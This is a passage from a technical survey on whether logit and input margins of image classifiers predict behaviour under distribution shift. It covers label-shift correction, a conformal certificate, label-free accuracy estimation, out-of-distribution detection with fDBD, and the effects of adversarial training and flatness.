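A change in how common the classes are, known as label shift, can produce errors that no consistency test detects. One of Kalita and Singh's datasets contains retinal scans in four classes. Scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, make up 8% of the training set and normal scans make up 47%, but each class is a quarter of the test set. A frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions.

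Removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10. The network then recognised 9% of the birds and cats in a balanced test set, although 82% of the mild changes to these images left its predictions the same.

The standard correction adds to each class's logit the logarithm of the ratio of its share in the new data to its share in the training data. For the scans, this raises the drusen logit relative to the normal logit by log(0.472/0.080), or 1.77. A scan originally classified as normal is reclassified if its drusen logit was less than 1.77 below its normal logit. Across all the networks trained on these scans, the correction raised the share of drusen scans classified correctly from 14% to 53%.

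Here the logit margin identifies which decisions will change, provided that one knows the new class shares. The gap between accuracy and average consistency shrank by about 40% when Kalita and Singh used the true shares, and by about 15% when they estimated the shares from unlabelled data.

### The conformal no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh's certificate, described earlier, accepts an image if its logit margin is above a threshold set on unlabelled calibration images. Each calibration image contributes one value, √2 times the farthest its logits move under the six changes. The method is "conformal", meaning it uses only the ranks of these values and assumes nothing about their distribution. With 1,000 calibration images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value.

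If one of the six changes would flip a certified image, the flip inequality implies that the image's own value is above the threshold. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its value is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so the chance that it ranks above the 951st calibration value is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

In 84 runs, the certificate covered 23.2% of images on average, and 0.02% of all images were both certified and flipped (0.3% in the worst run). Certified images were classified correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest.

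These results are much better than the guarantee, which limits the number of certified images that flip as a share of all images, not of certified images. With 23.2% of images certified, a 5% limit would allow more than a fifth of the certified images to flip. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images, so the limit would hold even if all of them flipped.

Distribution shift can void the guarantee because the values for new images may no longer follow the same distribution as those for the calibration images. Suppose the threshold is 8, but the six changes move the logits of images from a new camera further, giving values of up to 12. An image with a margin of 9 then gets a certificate even though one of the changes may flip its predicted class, and this could happen far more often than the promised 5%.

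In Kalita and Singh's test on corrupted images, no certified prediction flipped. But margins had shrunk so much that the certificate covered only 0.02% to 0.8% of images, so this is weak evidence of safety under shift. An operator can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on unlabeled images from the new source, although a certified prediction can still be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

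The simplest way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data is to average its confidence. If confidence is well calibrated and averages 0.9, about 90% of the predictions should be right. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains how this fails for radar detectors, which tend to assign high confidence to wrong classes when the echoes differ from those in training. The average then overstates accuracy.

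A second method uses a confidence threshold instead of the average. It sets the threshold on labelled data from the original source so that the share of inputs below it equals the error rate. The share of new inputs below the threshold is then the estimated error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of its validation images wrong, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of all validation images. If 25% of the new images fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%, even if average confidence is still 0.85.

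The threshold method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, so the score can be the logit margin. Multiplying the logits by ten would then multiply the threshold by ten and leave the estimate unchanged. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies the same rule to a score that combines the predictions of two models. The combined predictions only approximate the true labels, but the rule works as long as they put each input on the right side of the threshold.

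Kalita and Singh compared these estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The threshold on maximum probability had an average error of 4.9 percentage points, while average confidence had an average error of 9.1. Replacing the maximum probability with the consistency score raised the threshold method's error to 12.4 points.

Both methods assume covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input doesn't. The loan example violates this assumption. The applicants' incomes are the same before and after the recession, so an estimate based on unlabelled incomes won't change even if accuracy does, whichever margin or threshold it uses.

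The estimates can fail even when the shift is purely covariate. Adding noise to a photograph of a dog rarely changes the correct label, yet on the benchmark with four types of noise, an operator who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by 38 points. The threshold method also overestimates accuracy if wrong predictions move above the threshold.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with dispersity, a measure of how widely the predictions spread across the classes. A network that confidently assigns nearly every input to one class would have low dispersity. This could reveal a failure that confidence misses, although dispersity might also be low because most of the new data really belongs to one class.

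Margins are more useful for detecting that a shift has occurred. Kalita and Singh chose alarm thresholds using some corruptions and tested them on others. Balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.91 for an alarm based on the logit margin, 0.94 for one based on the maximum probability and 0.72 for one based on the consistency score.

### Clean accuracy as the baseline

A measure that predicts accuracy on ordinary test data can also correlate with accuracy on shifted data, even if it contains no information about the shift. This is because networks that do well on ordinary test data often do well on shifted data too, and Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the relationship is often close to linear. The constrained margins of Mouton and colleagues predict ordinary test accuracy, so they should correlate with accuracy on shifted data for that reason alone.

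A fair test of a robustness measure is whether it improves on predictions of accuracy under shift made from clean accuracy alone. Suppose that, across many networks, accuracy under shift is about 1.2 times clean accuracy minus 30 points. A network with 90% clean accuracy should then get 78% under shift. If it gets 82%, the extra 4 points are its effective robustness, which a useful measure should predict.

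In Kalita and Singh's set of 13 networks, the consistency score added little to clean accuracy as a predictor of accuracy on unseen families of corruption. Clean accuracy alone ranked the networks almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. After they controlled for it, the correlation for consistency was only 0.08. One badly trained network accounted for most of the 0.79 correlation between consistency and effective robustness. Without that network, and with the line refitted on a logit scale, the correlation was 0.19 and could easily have arisen by chance.

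The value of 0.99 may be unusually high, because all 13 networks had a final layer trained on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. Clean accuracy is also a single number for each network, so it can't show how a network's accuracy varies across shifted datasets. The confidence methods estimate this variation, which is harder, so their estimates can be useful even with an error of about 5 points.

### Recognising inputs from unknown classes

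A large margin is poor evidence that an input belongs to a known class. The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) gives (2, 1) an ℓ2 margin of 2 and gives (20, 10) a margin of 20, even if every training example was within 5 of the origin.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, correct for this by comparing distances to the boundary with distance from the training data. Their detector, fDBD, works on the features that enter the final layer:

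1. For every class other than the predicted one, compute the distance to the tie with that class, as for the feature-space margin.
2. Average these distances over all the other classes.
3. Divide by the distance from the input's features to the mean of the training features.

Inputs with low scores count as unknown. If the training mean is at the origin, the linear classifier gives both (2, 1) and (20, 10) a score of 0.894, so moving an input further out in the same direction no longer raises its score. The division also removes the dependence on feature scale that makes plain feature-space margins hard to compare between models.

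Liu and Qin tested each detector on four sets of images from outside the training classes. The table gives averages for networks trained with cross-entropy. "Accepted" is the share of these images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of images from the training classes. Energy is a smoothed version of the highest logit, and the nearest-neighbour score is the distance to similar training images in feature space.

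| Score | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, accepted | ImageNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 60.8% | 0.901 | 67.0% | 0.820 |
| Energy | 44.9% | 0.918 | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.7% | 0.942 | 54.0% | 0.850 |
| fDBD | 31.1% | 0.942 | 51.2% | 0.893 |

fDBD had the best averages and added almost no computing time, but it still accepted about half of the unknown images on ImageNet. It also didn't win on every set. For pictures of textures, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 11.8% and fDBD 37.5%.

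The detector's performance improved steadily as Liu and Qin averaged over more boundaries, and was best with all of them. Its success therefore isn't mainly due to the feature-space margin, which is the distance to the nearest boundary alone. Without the division in step 3, the average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.893 to 0.865, about the same as for the energy score. Distance from the training mean, used alone, performed close to chance.

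The best detector depends on the network and on how unfamiliar the inputs are, according to a broader comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 22 scores on networks trained on four image datasets, and sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the training data.

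On convolutional networks, energy and the highest logit were among the best scores for the near group, and fDBD was among the best for the middle and far groups. The paper calls energy and the highest logit "margin-based", but neither subtracts the second-highest logit. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a few main directions of the training features reconstruct a new input's features. For catching mistakes on known classes, simple probability scores did best on both types of network, which agrees with Kalita and Singh's results.

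Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse, which was much stronger in the convolutional networks. Their method of shortlisting detectors by measuring collapse worked well when transferred from one convolutional architecture to another. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, it did only about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. An operator with a different kind of network therefore can't yet rely on these measurements to decide whether to use fDBD.

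### Adversarially trained networks under natural shift

Adversarial training enlarges input margins, but this doesn't reliably help under natural shift. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but greatly lowered accuracy under severe loss of contrast.

The evidence is against larger input margins as a predictor of how well networks detect unknown classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture and different training recipes. Average detection performance rose with clean accuracy from the adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, so the networks with larger input margins were among the weaker detectors. Their lower clean accuracy may explain this, but accuracy can't be the only factor in the study, because some recipes that raised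 it further made detection slightly worse.

Larger margins can directly cause harm when the values of a misleading feature are easy to separate. For example, a dataset of land bird and water bird pictures might have two measurements per picture, the bird's shape and the background. The shape has the value 1 or −1 and always indicates the correct class. The background has the value 3 or −3 and matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures.

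| Rule | Input margin | Training accuracy | Training accuracy under attacks of size 2 | Accuracy when only half the backgrounds match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the background | 3 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Use the bird's shape | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Adversarial training with perturbations of size 2 would lead the classifier to rely on the background, because the background withstands the attack. The resulting classifier has three times the input margin, but it does no better than guessing when the backgrounds no longer match the classes.

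Earlier theory found this trade-off for adversarial training in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and also in ℓ∞ when the misleading feature has a larger scale. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identify conditions under which the effect reverses. They fit a linear classifier to data with one reliable and one misleading feature, perturb the training data against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They test the second classifier on data where the misleading feature no longer predicts the label.

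When the misleading feature was moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy under shift in a wide range of cases. When the correlation was strong, they helped only if the reliable feature was easier to separate. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns with standard adversarial training. Because their experiments use synthetic data, the results explain how adversarial training can help or hurt, but don't establish which is more common on real data.

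### Flatness under natural shift

Yoo and Yoon argue that flatness also protects against shift. They trained networks with five kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Their theory predicts that augmentation leads to flatter solutions if some of the copies stay close to the originals. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results. The first flatness measure is based on the average loss under random weight changes, and the second on how much weight noise a network tolerates. For both measures, lower values mean a flatter solution.

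| Training | Loss under weight changes | Noise-tolerance measure | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 2.37 | 179.9 | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 1.87 | 155.7 | 42.6% |
| RandAugment | 1.67 | 151.2 | 46.6% |
| PixMix | 1.40 | 136.1 | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 2.38 | 71.6 | 62.3% |
| StyleAug | 3.39 | 135.5 | 70.9% |

The first measure ranks the six networks almost exactly by their error on corrupted images, with a Kendall correlation of 0.87. The second measure's correlation is −0.20, because it ranks DeepAugment and StyleAug, the two worst networks, as the flattest. So whether flatness predicts robustness to corruption depends on the measure. Augmentation could also improve accuracy directly, by training the network on images that resemble the corrupted ones, so even the high correlation doesn't establish that flatness caused the robustness.

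A classifier can improve on corrupted images and still have little resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10, PixMix cut the error on corrupted images from 30.5% to 10.6%. Under an ℓ∞ attack, its error was 99.5%, slightly worse than the 98.5% without augmentation, but under an ℓ2 attack, it reduced the error from 77.7% to 65.2%.

The pattern doesn't hold when the style of the images changes. On PACS, which tests whether a network can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style such as sketches or cartoons, StyleAug had the highest accuracy, at 83.7%. PixMix had 79.5%, slightly lower than the 79.8% without augmentation. On OfficeHome, a similar test with everyday objects, PixMix lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 63.7%. The comparison is only rough because the flatness figures in the table come from CIFAR networks, but an augmentation that gives flat solutions on one dataset doesn't guarantee robustness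 to a change of style.

Yoo and Yoon's bound on the error under shift includes a term that shrinks with flatness and the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new data assign to any set of inputs. If the old data are photographs, the new data are sketches, and one can always tell them apart, this difference equals 1. The bound on the error rate is then at least 100%, however flat the solution is.
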